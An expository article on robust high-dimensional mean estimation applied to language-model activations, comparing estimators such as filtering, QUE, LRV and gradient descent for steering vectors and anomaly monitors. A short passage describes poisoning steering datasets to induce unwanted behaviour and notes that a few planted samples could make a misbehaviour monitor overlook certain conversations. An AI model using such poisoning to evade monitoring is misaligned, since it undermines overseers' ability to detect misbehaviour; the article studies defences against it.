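# Does high-dimensional robust statistics work on neural network activations?

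## What is robust mean estimation, and why apply it to neural network activations?

Robust mean estimation is the task of estimating the average of a population from a sample in which some of the data points are wrong. Statisticians have studied it since the 1960s, but until 2016 the methods with good guarantees were practical only for data with a few measurements per data point. That year, two groups of computer scientists published the first algorithms that run in reasonable time and lose little or no accuracy as the number of measurements grows. Researchers who study language models routinely average lists of several thousand internal numbers, called activations, often over datasets that another language model wrote or labelled. Those datasets may contain errors, so the newer algorithms might give better averages.

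### Activations and why researchers average them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers using information from other tokens but normally keeps the list the same length. A layer's output for one token is called an activation vector, or activation. In Llama-3-8B, one of Meta's open models, an activation has 4,096 entries (*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, 2026). Each activation is therefore a point in a space of d = 4,096 dimensions, and a dataset of n activations is a cloud of n such points.

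A single activation reflects the topic, grammar and wording of the text as well as what the researcher wants to study. Averaging over many examples lets the irrelevant parts cancel. The best-known use of this averaging is to compute a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) set out a recipe that much later work follows. They make two copies of a two-choice question, one ending with the answer that shows a behaviour and the other with the answer that shows its opposite. They record the activation at the answer letter in each copy, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over the dataset. They argue that using hundreds of pairs instead of one reduces the noise in the result.

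In an example from Braun (2026), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the copy of the prompt that ends with the impatient answer is the positive example of "myopic" behaviour. Braun averages over 250 such samples per vector. The average of the paired differences equals the average of the positive activations minus the average of the negative ones, so a steering vector is the difference of two means, and errors in either mean affect the vector. More elaborate constructions exist, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts the difference of means as the simpler and well-supported choice.

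Averages can also represent classes. *ReMaD* (2026) summarises a scheme in which each class's centre is the mean activation of its training samples, and an input far from every centre probably belongs to no known class. A centre can also represent something as narrow as one sense of a word. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) averages activations for the word "field" over 400 sentences in which it means farmland.

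Anomaly detectors also need a reference point, usually a mean. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) computed the mean and spread of activations on safe conversations, then used them to score each new conversation by how far it lies from the safe ones. Adding this score to a guard model, a classifier trained to flag unsafe conversations, raised average detection of unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour from 38.8% to 44.8%, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations. One of the baselines in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) also measures distance from the global mean of safe samples. In both methods, an error in the mean would affect every score.

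### Where the bad samples come from

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, describe several ways a steering dataset can be corrupted. An automatic generator may malfunction and produce text unrelated to the behaviour. Labels may be flipped, which puts examples of the behaviour among the examples of its absence. Or someone may deliberately add examples of a different behaviour, hoping that the steering vector will induce that behaviour too. They add that the people who build these datasets have not always reviewed or protected them carefully.

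The first two routes are plausible given how the datasets are made. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 write their questions on hallucination and refusal. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to rate each response from 0 to 100 for a trait such as altruism, and keeps a pair only if the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one below 50. A small rating error can put a response near 50 on the wrong side of the cutoff. Feng and colleagues had one language model write responses at a chosen level of harmful intent and another score how harmful each response was, then used that score to decide which conversations counted as safe.

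Their experiments also happen to show how much a few samples can matter. The detector at first flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that had been machine-translated into Swahili. After they added just 20 Swahili conversations to its training data, the rate fell to 7.6%. They intended this improvement, and it probably came more from a change in the detector's estimate of spread than from a change in its mean. Still, someone who wanted the detector to overlook a certain kind of conversation might need to slip very few examples of it into the training data.

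### Two models of corruption

Proving anything about an estimator requires specifying how the data can be corrupted. Inliers are samples from the population of interest, outliers are all other samples, and ε is the fraction of the data that are outliers. In 1964, the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model in which each sample comes from the inlier distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some other, arbitrary distribution with probability ε. The corruption in this model can add outliers without changing or removing any inliers.

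Strong contamination gives the adversary more power. The adversary sees all n clean samples, then replaces up to εn of its choice with arbitrary points. This is the main model in two surveys of the field, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) and *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024).

The same distinction applies to activation datasets. Randomly flipped labels fit Huber's model, because the positive set becomes a mixture of mostly positive activations and a few negative ones. A biased filter deletes samples selectively, which only the strong model allows. If the rater in the altruism example consistently underrates one style of generous answer, those answers drop out of the dataset and the average shifts, even though the remaining answers are all genuine.

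Neither model makes the problem solvable by itself. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a distribution whose mean depends entirely on a small fraction ε of its mass. An adversary who may replace that fraction can erase all information about the mean. Every guarantee therefore has to assume something about the inliers, and the usual starting assumption is that they are Gaussian.

### Why high dimension makes it hard

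The mean of a cloud of points is the point found by averaging each coordinate over the cloud. The variance in a direction is the average squared deviation from the mean along that direction. The covariance matrix is a d-by-d table from which one can compute the variance in any direction. Its eigenvectors are the cloud's principal axes, and each eigenvalue is the variance along the corresponding axis, so the largest eigenvalue is the largest variance in any direction.

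A Gaussian in d dimensions is a distribution whose projection onto any line is a bell curve. It is standard if its mean is zero and its variance is one in every direction. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space so that any other Gaussian also has variance one in every direction. If the covariance is known, an analyst can whiten the data, estimate the mean, and undo the transformation. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate the covariance from the same corrupted sample, and for d = 4,096 the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

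In standard Gaussian data with d = 4,096, a sample's squared distance from the mean is the sum of 4,096 squared coordinates, each of which averages one. The sum is therefore about 4,096, and the distance about √d = 64. A sum of so many independent terms varies little relative to its size, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between 62 and 66 units from the mean.

Suppose 80 of n = 800 samples are outliers, so ε = 0.1, and an adversary puts all 80 close together at a distance of 64 from the true mean, exactly as far out as a typical inlier. A rule that discards distant points will either keep the whole cluster or discard much of the good data with it. The inliers lie in all directions from the mean and mostly cancel in the average, but the outliers all deviate in the same direction, so they shift the sample mean by 0.1 × 64 = 6.4 units, or ε√d in general.

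Even without the cluster, the average would have some error from sampling noise. Each coordinate of a mean over n clean samples has variance 1/n. These variances add up to d/n over d coordinates, so the typical error is √(d/n), which here is √(4,096/800), or about 2.3. The error of 6.4 from the cluster is nearly three times as large.

The ratio of the shift to the noise is ε√n, which doesn't depend on the dimension. At ε = 0.1, the shift is larger than the noise once there are more than 100 samples, and collecting more data at the same rate of corruption shrinks the noise but not the shift. A higher dimension does make the cluster harder to detect. In one dimension, a point 64 standard deviations from the mean would be obvious.

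The cluster doesn't have to be especially tight either. If the outliers have half the inliers' variance and are centred 45 units from the mean, they also lie about 64 units from it and still shift it by 4.5.

Anderson and Phillips measured the effect on synthetic data with n = d = 500 and a tenth of the samples corrupted. The arithmetic above predicts a combined error from shift and noise of about 2.4 for the plain sample mean, and they observed 2.47. The best robust estimator in the same test had an error of 1.04.

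Deletion alone does much less harm to Gaussian data. Removing the tenth of a standard Gaussian that lies farthest in one direction shifts its mean by about 0.2, in any number of dimensions. When Anderson and Phillips removed samples in this way, no estimator they tried improved on the sample mean.

In one dimension, the median solves the problem of outliers. Taking the median of each coordinate separately extends it to higher dimensions, but the error can again grow like ε√d. Tukey's median, another generalisation, avoids that growth but is intractable to compute even in moderate dimensions. Kamath quotes Huber complaining in 1997 that recent proposals could not handle a matrix of 2,000 by 50. That matrix has 40 samples for every dimension, while the steering example has about one sample for every five dimensions.

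The 2016 algorithms avoid the dilemma by examining the outliers together. The corrupted data has a variance of about 370 along the line from the true mean to the cluster, while clean data would have a variance near one. A computer can efficiently search for directions with unusually high variance.

### What counts as success

Nobody knows the true mean of real activations, so experimenters usually start from a dataset they trust, inject the corruption themselves, and compare each estimate with the inlier mean, the plain average of the uncorrupted samples. Anderson and Phillips treat the inlier mean as the practical limit for a robust estimator, since an algorithm that matched it would have removed the whole effect of the outliers. But the inlier mean also has sampling noise, about 2.4 units for the 720 good samples in the example. On synthetic inliers with many extreme values, Anderson and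 Phillips found several robust estimators that beat it. The trusted dataset may also contain mislabelled examples.

By this standard, robust estimators have had mixed results on activations. Anderson and colleagues computed steering vectors from 800 training pairs. They found that most of the robust estimators they tried did little to undo the corruption, but one often came close to the inlier mean. They think the others most likely failed because the data did not match the algorithms' assumptions.

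That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the successful estimator worked. A proof of robustness applies only to data that meet its assumptions, and the strongest results assume Gaussian inliers, a known covariance and far more samples than dimensions. When these assumptions fail, the algorithm may still work, but there is no guarantee. We therefore need to know how far activations depart from the assumptions, and how those particular departures affect each estimator.

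## How do the main robust estimators work?

Robust estimators differ mainly in the information they use to tell good samples from bad. The oldest treat each coordinate separately. Others measure each sample's distance from a centre or average the samples in blocks, and the newest use the covariance matrix.

The previous section's example, in which a cluster of 80 outliers shifts the mean of 800 samples by 6.4, shows how these choices matter. The figures for this example leave out sampling noise to keep the arithmetic simple.

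### Coordinate by coordinate

The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values of each coordinate and takes the middle one, with no settings to choose. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also sorts each coordinate, but discards a fraction τ of the values at each end and averages the rest. The analyst chooses τ, normally as an upper estimate of the share of outliers. Both estimators process each coordinate separately, so a sample whose value is discarded in one coordinate can still count in the others. Both are fast, with a running time roughly proportional to nd, the number of entries in the dataset.

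Estimators that treat each coordinate separately, such as the coordinate-wise median, give answers that depend on the choice of axes. Take three points in the plane, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The median of each coordinate is 0, so the estimate is (0, 0). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, take the medians along the new axes and convert back, the estimate is (½, ½). The ordinary mean is the same point whichever axes we use.

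In high dimensions the effect can be large. If the cluster of 80 outliers lies along one coordinate axis, its value is 64 in that coordinate and zero in all the others. The median of that coordinate moves by 0.14 and the others don't move, so the total error is 0.14. If the cluster lies along the diagonal instead, its value is 1 in every coordinate, well within the normal range. All 4,096 medians then move by 0.14, and the combined error is 0.14 × √4,096, or about 8.9, which is worse than the sample mean's. The trimmed mean with τ = 0.1 has an error of 8 on the diagonal cluster, because it cuts each coordinate at about ±1.22, which keeps every outlier and discards only inliers.

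Anderson and Phillips randomly rotated their outlier cluster in every trial so that no axis would bias the results. This is fair for a general test, but it removes any advantage these estimators might have if real outliers differ from inliers in only a few coordinates.

### By distance from a centre

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples. If each sample pulled on the estimate with the same force, however far away it was, the geometric median would be the point where the pulls balance. If the 80 outliers moved from 64 units away to a million, the sample mean would shift by about 100,000, while the geometric median would barely move. Cohen, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time*, point out that it tolerates arbitrary corruption of up to half the data, and that rotating the data rotates the estimate in the same way.

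But tolerating corruption in this sense only means that the error stays bounded. In the example, each inlier is about 64 units from the true mean, nearly perpendicular to the direction of the cluster, so its pull mostly cancels against the pulls of other inliers. The inliers balance the outliers only when the estimate has moved about 7.2 units towards the cluster, which is again slightly worse than the sample mean. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) uses a similar arrangement to prove that the geometric median's error can grow with √d.

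The usual way to compute the geometric median is Endre Weiszfeld's 1937 algorithm. It averages the samples with weights inversely proportional to their distance from the current estimate, then repeats with the new estimate. In high dimensions most distances are similar, so the weights are nearly equal and the result stays close to the sample mean. Each step takes about nd operations for n samples in d dimensions, but Cohen and colleagues warn that the algorithm may converge slowly or not at all. Their method has a guaranteed running time proportional to nd, up to logarithmic factors.

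Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, designed a distance-based estimator for clean data with many extreme values. It takes a rough first estimate κ from part of the samples, finds the t samples farthest from κ, and returns

κ + (1/n) × the sum of (xᵢ − κ) over the remaining samples.

The remaining samples exclude the t farthest and the group that produced κ. The original form still divides by n, so it down-weights the farthest samples by counting every excluded sample as if it lay exactly at κ. Anderson and Phillips also tested a simplified form that averages the remaining samples directly and uses κ only to choose which samples to drop. The simplified form had slightly lower errors, and the choice of first estimate made no meaningful difference to either form.

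The theorem's settings are unusable on small datasets because its formula for t, the number of samples to exclude, gives at least 3.7 million. Anderson and Phillips instead set t = τn and computed κ from half the data.

Like the geometric median, the Lee-Valiant estimator has trouble with a cluster of outliers at the same distance as the inliers. Suppose κ is 6 units off in the direction of the cluster. The outliers are then 58 units from κ and the inliers about 64.3, so the 80 farthest samples are all inliers. Dropping them raises the outliers' share from 10% to 11% and the error to about 7.1. The estimator works far better on outliers that lie well outside the shell of inliers, because it drops those first.

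### By averaging blocks

Median of means splits the samples into k blocks, averages each block, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the k averages. Because the median is coordinate-wise, the estimate depends on the choice of axes. *Mean estimation in high dimension* (Lugosi, 2022) explains why the method suits data with extreme values. In one dimension, the average of a block of n/k samples typically falls within σ√(k/n) of the true mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the data. Extreme values may distort a few block averages, but the median stays close to the true mean as long as most of the averages do. Lugosi's one-dimensional guarantee uses about 8 log(1/δ) blocks for a failure probability of δ, or 37 blocks for a probability of 1%. Anderson and Phillips used 10 blocks by default.

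The median of block averages resists outliers only if most blocks contain none. If we randomly assign the example's 800 samples to 10 blocks, each block gets about 8 outliers, which shift its average by about 6.4, so the median of the averages shifts by about 6.4 too. For more than half the blocks to have no outliers, each block could contain at most about six samples.

Anderson and Phillips nevertheless found that median of means came close to the inlier mean on a similar cluster, which they call surprising. Random blocks would not produce this result. Possibly the outliers were next to each other in the dataset and each block was a run of consecutive samples, so one or two blocks contained all the outliers. The same could happen in a real dataset if a single faulty batch produced all the bad examples.

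Lugosi also describes stronger versions, which look for a point close to the median of the block averages in every direction at once. Finding such a point naively takes time exponential in d. Later researchers found fast algorithms and showed that the problem is essentially equivalent to reweighting samples using their covariance.

### Why a shift in the mean raises the variance

The covariance methods use the fact that a small share of outliers can shift the mean a long way only by raising the variance in some direction. One dimension is enough to derive it. Let the inliers have mean 0 and variance 1, and put a share ε of the samples at distance D. The mean of all the samples is εD. Their average squared value is (1 − ε) + εD², and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

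(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)D².

The outliers therefore shift the mean by εD and add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance. If we call the shift s, then D = s/ε and the added variance is s²(1 − ε)/ε. At ε = 0.1 this is 9s², so a shift of one unit adds 9 to the variance and a shift of 6.4 adds about 369. A smaller share of outliers adds more variance for the same shift, because the outliers have to lie farther out to cause it.

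In many dimensions, the same formula gives the variance along the line between the centre of the inliers and the centre of the outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane include one more term, for the spread of the outliers around their own centre, which can only increase the variance. So if no direction has unusually high variance, the sample mean must be nearly right. A small shift can still go undetected, because replacing a fraction ε of the inliers with a tight cluster lowers the variance from 1 to 1 − ε before the cluster's distance from the inliers adds to it. Outliers can therefore shift the mean by about ε, or 0.1 in the example, without raising the variance above 1.

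An algorithm that relies on this fact doesn't have to find every outlier. Diakonikolas and Kane note that outliers scattered in random directions may be impossible to distinguish from inliers, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. Outliers shift the mean much only if they lie in a common direction, and those outliers also raise the variance.

High variance doesn't imply a shifted mean. Two equal groups of outliers on opposite sides of the mean can raise the variance without moving the mean. The inliers may also have high variance in some directions. An algorithm that tests for excess variance therefore needs a baseline for the inliers' variance.

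### Eigenvalue filtering

The direction of largest variance is the covariance matrix's top eigenvector. A computer can find it by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the covariance matrix until the vector's direction stops changing. Each multiplication takes about nd operations. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues build a filter on this computation in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2018).

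The analyst first whitens the data using the covariance of the inliers. Each round of the filter then tests for outliers by comparing the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance with a threshold. If the eigenvalue is below the threshold, the algorithm stops and returns the mean of the remaining samples. Otherwise, it projects the samples onto the top eigenvector, removes those that lie too far out, and repeats the process with the rest. In the implementation that Anderson and Phillips describe, the threshold is 1 + 3τ log(1/τ), which is about 1.7 for τ = 0.1. This threshold requires far more samples than dimensions, so they use a higher one for small datasets.

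The filter decides which samples are too far out by comparing the share of samples beyond each distance with the share expected under a Gaussian. In the example, the largest eigenvalue is about 370, so the test fails. Along the top eigenvector, the inliers form a bell curve of width 1. The outliers lie 64 units away, where a Gaussian would have no samples, so one round of pruning removes them.

Diakonikolas and colleagues had to adjust the filter to make it practical. A direct implementation of the earlier theory often removed no outliers because its bounds were too cautious. They replaced the fixed cutoff with a search that tightens or loosens the cutoff until the filter discards 0.5 to 1.5 times the expected share of outliers. They also measured distances along the eigenvector from the median instead of the mean, since the outliers have already shifted the mean. In the example, the outliers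 move the median by only 0.14.

When the inliers have bounded variance but may not be Gaussian, the algorithm can't compare them with a bell curve, so Diakonikolas and colleagues choose the cutoff at random. The version in Diakonikolas and Kane removes each sample with probability proportional to a score, such as its squared deviation along the top eigenvector. If the outliers account for most of the total score, the algorithm removes more outliers than inliers on average. In the example, the 80 outliers account for about 90% of the total squared deviation from the sample mean.

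Each round of filtering takes about nd operations, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, an adversary puts groups of outliers in d perpendicular directions and the filter needs d rounds to find them all, or about nd² operations in total. Diakonikolas and Kane report that a randomised filter usually needs only a few rounds on real datasets with added outliers.

### Quantum entropy scoring

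Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, set out to avoid this one-direction-at-a-time search. Their method, QUE, scores each sample on all the high-variance directions at once. With Σ for the covariance matrix and x̄ for the sample mean, the score of sample xᵢ is

qᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ U (xᵢ − x̄), where U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ).

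The matrix exponential exp(αΣ) has the same eigenvectors as Σ, but each eigenvalue λ becomes e^(αλ). Dividing by the trace, the sum of these new eigenvalues, makes them add up to 1. So the score is a weighted average of the sample's squared deviations along the principal axes, and axes with more variance get exponentially more weight. The name comes from the derivation, in which U maximises a combination of variance and quantum entropy, a measure of how even the weights are.

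The parameter α determines how much the high-variance axes dominate. At α = 0 every axis has weight 1/d, and the score is the squared distance from the sample mean divided by d. As α grows without limit, all the weight moves to the top eigenvector, and the score becomes the squared deviation along it, which the eigenvalue filter also uses. Dong and colleagues recommend α = 4 for outlier detection, after dividing Σ by its largest eigenvalue. The top axis then has about 55 (e⁴) times the weight of an axis with no variance. Anderson and Phillips saw little change in their results for α between 0.5 and 200.

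The running example shows why a moderate α can be enough. An outlier's squared distance from the sample mean is about 3,300 and an inlier's is about 4,100, so at α = 0 the outliers look more normal than the inliers. At α = 4, the top axis has only 1.3% of the total weight because the other 4,095 axes share the rest. But the outliers deviate so far along the top axis that they score about 43, compared with 1.5 for a typical inlier.

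The eigenvalue filter also finds a single cluster like this one at once, so QUE isn't needed here. QUE helps when there are several groups of outliers in different directions. In synthetic tests in 128 dimensions, Dong and colleagues found that its advantage over scoring by the top eigenvector alone grew with the number of outlier directions. Like the filter, QUE assumes that high variance is a sign of outliers, so Dong and colleagues whiten the data first, using a clean reference dataset where one exists.

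To estimate a mean, Anderson and Phillips use the QUE score inside the filter's loop. Each round removes the fraction τ/2 of samples with the highest scores, and the loop stops when the largest eigenvalue passes the same detection test. Dong and colleagues prove their guarantees for a more elaborate version that also uses the results of earlier rounds. Its number of rounds grows like (log d)², and it approximates the scores without forming the full matrix exponential. Its running time is proportional to nd up to logarithmic factors.

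### Halving the dimensions

Lai and colleagues are more cautious about the top eigenvector, because an adversary can use it as a decoy. A few outliers placed far out along one axis, on opposite sides of the mean, make that axis the top eigenvector without shifting the mean along it. The other outliers can then shift the mean in a perpendicular direction. The filter would remove the decoys first and then move on to the next direction. The Lai-Rao-Vempala algorithm (LRV) instead looks for a large set of directions in which the mean must already be accurate.

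The algorithm starts with the coordinate-wise median as a rough centre and gives each sample a weight of exp(−r²/s²), where r is the sample's distance from the centre and s² is proportional to a robust estimate of the total variance. With the setting Anderson and Phillips used, a typical inlier gets a weight of 0.37 and a sample twice as far out gets 0.02. The algorithm then computes the weighted covariance matrix and splits its principal axes into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. In the low-variance half, it uses the weighted mean as its estimate. It projects the data onto the high-variance half and repeats the procedure there until one dimension is left, where it uses the median. For d = 4,096, this takes 12 halvings.

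The weights limit how much variance the outliers can add. Suppose they effectively confine the outliers to within 64 units of the true mean. A tenth of the samples at that distance can add at most 0.1 × 4,096, or about 410, to the total variance over all directions. If they added more than 0.2 in each of 2,048 perpendicular directions, the total would exceed 410. So the outliers add at most 0.2 to the variance in any direction in the low-variance half, and by the formula for the variance, the mean in that half can be off by at most about 0.15. The same bound applies after every halving. Because the errors are in perpendicular directions, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 12 of them come to about 0.5. The error grows with the dimension only through the number of halvings.

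This form of LRV doesn't require an estimate of the share of outliers, and it estimates the scale of the data on its own. It needs a full set of principal axes, which takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations by standard methods. The first round takes most of the computation, since each later round has half as many dimensions as the one before. Lai and colleagues report that a run on 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions took a couple of seconds on a laptop.

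### Gradient descent on sample weights

A filtering algorithm never restores a sample it has removed. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) instead gives every sample an adjustable weight and searches for the weights that make the largest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix as small as possible. The weights add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − 2ε)n), so the algorithm must spread the weight over at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of the data. Without this cap, it could put all the weight on one sample, which would make the variance zero without giving a useful estimate of the mean.

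Each step finds the top eigenvector of the current weighted covariance and lowers each sample's weight in proportion to its squared deviation from the weighted mean along that eigenvector. It then projects the weights onto the nearest values that satisfy the constraints, which is why the method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). A sample that loses weight in one step can regain it later.

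Although the objective isn't convex, Cheng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any point where gradient descent can make little or no further progress gives a mean close to the true one. Their bound on the number of steps is large. It grows like n²d⁴, or like nd³/ε for a smoothed version of the objective. *Outlier-Robust Sparse Estimation via Non-Convex Optimization* (2021) gives a simpler proof with a smaller bound on the number of steps, and covers a wider range of distributions. Anderson and Phillips ran only 15 steps, so the proofs offer little direct support for the procedure they tested.

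### Settings and running times

The trimmed mean, Lee-Valiant, the eigenvalue filter, QUE and PGD all take an expected share of outliers, τ, as input. Anderson and Phillips found that the best estimators were not very sensitive to τ as long as it was at least the true share. Setting τ too high hurt the trimmed mean and the simplified Lee-Valiant estimator more, because τ directly sets how much data they discard. Their errors on clean data rose noticeably as τ increased.

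The filter and QUE also need the covariance of the inliers, at least well enough to rescale the data to variance 1. When it is unknown, Anderson and Phillips divide the data by the square root of the average variance per coordinate, which corrects the overall scale but not differences between directions. They compute the average from all the samples, including outliers, because a robust alternative was often too low. If the estimate is half the true variance, even clean data appears to have a variance of 2, fails the test at 1.7, and loses good samples round after round. An estimate that is too high makes the test too lenient, which they consider less harmful. The cluster in the running example barely affects the average, which is 0.99.

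The table gives the order of growth of each running time where it is simple to state. Anderson and Phillips measured the times in seconds on a 2022 MacBook Air with n = d = 500, using the higher-threshold versions of the filter and QUE. The sample mean took 0.0002 seconds in the same test. PGD took about 400 times as long as the filter. Part of that difference may come from the implementation, because 15 steps should not require much more computation than finding 15 top eigenvectors.

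| Estimator | Information used | Settings | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Order of the values in each coordinate | None | About nd |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | Order of the values in each coordinate | τ | About nd |
| Geometric median | Distances to all samples | None | About nd per Weiszfeld step |
| Lee-Valiant | Distances from a rough first estimate | τ; share of samples used for the first estimate | About nd |
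| Median of means | Averages of blocks | Number of blocks k | About nd |
| Eigenvalue filtering | Direction of largest variance | τ; inlier covariance | About nd per round, at most d rounds; 0.20 s |
| QUE | All directions, weighted by variance | τ; inlier covariance; α | About nd with fast approximations; 0.71 s |
| LRV | Distances, then the high- and low-variance halves of the space | Width of the distance weights | About nd² + d³; 0.81 s |
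| PGD | Direction of largest variance under adjustable weights | τ; number of steps | 82 s for 15 steps |

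## What do their guarantees assume about the data?

Under the theorems behind the covariance methods, the estimate is probably within a certain distance of the true mean wherever the adversary puts the outliers, provided there are enough inliers and they satisfy some condition. Stronger conditions give smaller distances. The theorems for median of means and the Lee-Valiant estimator instead concern clean data with extreme values.

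### Conditions and error rates

The strongest results assume Gaussian inliers with a known covariance, so the analyst can whiten the data to give the inliers variance 1 in every direction. With on the order of d/ε² samples, efficient algorithms then estimate the mean to within about ε√ln(1/ε), an error that doesn't depend on the dimension d. The same result holds for sub-Gaussian inliers, whose extreme values are no more frequent in any direction than a Gaussian's.

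The weakest useful condition is that the inliers' variance is at most σ² in every direction. The inliers may be far from Gaussian, and the analyst needn't know their covariance. Diakonikolas and Kane give an error of about σ√ε for this case.

Bounds on higher moments give error rates in between. The k-th moment in a direction is the average of the k-th power of the deviation from the mean, and for k above 2 it is large when extreme values are common. If the covariance is known and the k-th moment is bounded in every direction, the error is about ε^(1−1/k). The table uses k = 4. It omits constants and logarithmic factors in the sample sizes, so its figures only indicate the scale.

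| Condition on the inliers | Error | Samples | Error at ε = 0.1 | Samples at ε = 0.1, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or sub-Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 0.15 | 410,000 |
| Bounded fourth moments, known covariance | ε^(3/4) | d/ε^(3/2) | 0.18 | 130,000 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | d/ε | 0.32σ | 41,000 |

Guarantees under weaker conditions need fewer samples because they allow a larger error. The required number is roughly the n at which sampling noise, √(d/n), falls to the level of the error caused by corruption.

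Kamath writes the error as a noise term, √(d/n), plus a contamination term. For the steering example, with n = 800 and d = 4,096, the noise term is 2.3 and the contamination term is 0.15 under the Gaussian condition or 0.32 under the variance condition with σ = 1. At this sample size, it hardly matters which condition holds. It matters more to avoid an error that grows like ε√d, which was 6.4 in the example.

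Contamination causes some error that no amount of data can remove. Suppose a tenth of a population lies 3.2 standard deviations away from the rest, which adds 0.9 to the variance and 0.32 to the mean. An adversary who may replace a tenth of the samples can swap those for ordinary ones, and no estimator could detect the change. The σ√ε rate is therefore the best possible under the variance condition, up to a constant. For Gaussians the corresponding limit is ε, because an adversary can make data from two Gaussians whose means are about ε apart look identical.

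### Stability

The guarantees in all three rows of the table rely on the same property of the clean sample, which Diakonikolas and Kane call (ε, δ)-stability. A sample is (ε, δ)-stable if, in every direction and whichever fraction ε of its points an adversary deletes, the mean of the remaining points is within δ of the true mean and their average squared deviation from the true mean is within δ²/ε of 1. Under each condition in the table, a large enough sample is very likely to be stable, with δ of the same order as the error listed for that condition.

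The value of δ depends on how much the tails contribute to the mean and variance. Deleting a tenth of a standard Gaussian moves the mean by at most about 0.2, but deleting the tenth farthest from the mean lowers the variance from 1 to 0.62. With heavier tails, the same deletions would have larger effects.

Stability makes the variance test from the previous section reliable. If the largest eigenvalue of the corrupted sample's covariance is at most 1 + λ, the sample mean is within O(δ + √(ελ)) of the true mean. The proof uses the earlier formula for the variance that outliers add, which assumed that the inliers have variance 1. At ε = 0.1, an adversary who first deletes the most extreme inliers lowers their variance to 0.62, so outliers can add more variance without being detected. They can lie 2.2 units away and shift the mean by 0.22, about twice the shift that is possible without targeted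 deletion. The factor √log(1/ε) in the Gaussian rate reflects the extra variance that outliers can add.

The assumptions enter the proof at different points:

- The weight of the tails determines δ.
- The sample size ensures that the two tests hold in all directions at once, and not just in one chosen beforehand.
- The known covariance supplies the baseline variance of 1. To show that a sample with no high-variance direction has an accurate mean, the proof only needs the inliers' variance not to be too low. The filter also needs it not to be too high, since otherwise the excess variance might come from the inliers.
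- Gaussian tails matter directly only for the filter with a fixed cutoff. Its proof requires that at most a fraction e^(−t²/2) of the inliers lie more than 2t + 2 from the mean in any direction, for every t.

Diakonikolas and Kane avoid the last requirement with their universal filter, a randomised filter that removes samples only from the fraction ε farthest out along the top eigenvector. It requires only stability and succeeds with probability at least 2/3.

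A clean sample of 800 points from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions is not stable enough for the universal filter's guarantee. The proof requires the stability parameter δ to be a small constant, but the sample mean is 2.3 from the true mean, so δ is at least 2.3.

It is also hard to verify that a larger dataset is stable, because this requires bounding the variance that any fraction ε of the samples could contribute in any direction. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, give an efficient algorithm that proves such bounds for Gaussian data, but only when n is well above ε²d². They also cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can work with far fewer samples.

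### When the covariance is unknown

The σ√ε guarantee still holds when the analyst knows only an upper bound σ² on the variance. The bound has to cover the direction of largest variance, so the guarantee is weak when variances are very unequal across directions.

The usual way to get close to the Gaussian rate is to estimate the covariance as well as the mean. Kamath gives the combined error for a Gaussian as about √(d²/n) + ε log(1/ε) in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and estimated Gaussians assign to any event. For the first term to fall to ε, n must be about d²/ε². At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is 1.7 billion samples, two million times as many as in the steering example.

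The d² arises because, for data centred at zero, the covariance matrix is the mean of the d-by-d matrices xxᵀ, so estimating it robustly is a robust mean problem in about d² dimensions. However, a robust mean estimator needs a bound on the covariance of the entries of xxᵀ, and that depends on the covariance of x, which the analyst is trying to find.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe how to resolve this circularity for Gaussians, whose fourth moments are a fixed function of their covariance. The algorithm starts with twice the sample covariance as an upper bound on the true covariance. This is safe because corruption can't shrink the sample covariance much, though it can inflate it a lot. The algorithm then uses the bound to compute a better estimate, uses that estimate to tighten the bound, and repeats. The Gaussian assumption matters more here than in mean estimation, although a bound on the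 fourth moments in terms of the covariance is enough for an error of order √ε.

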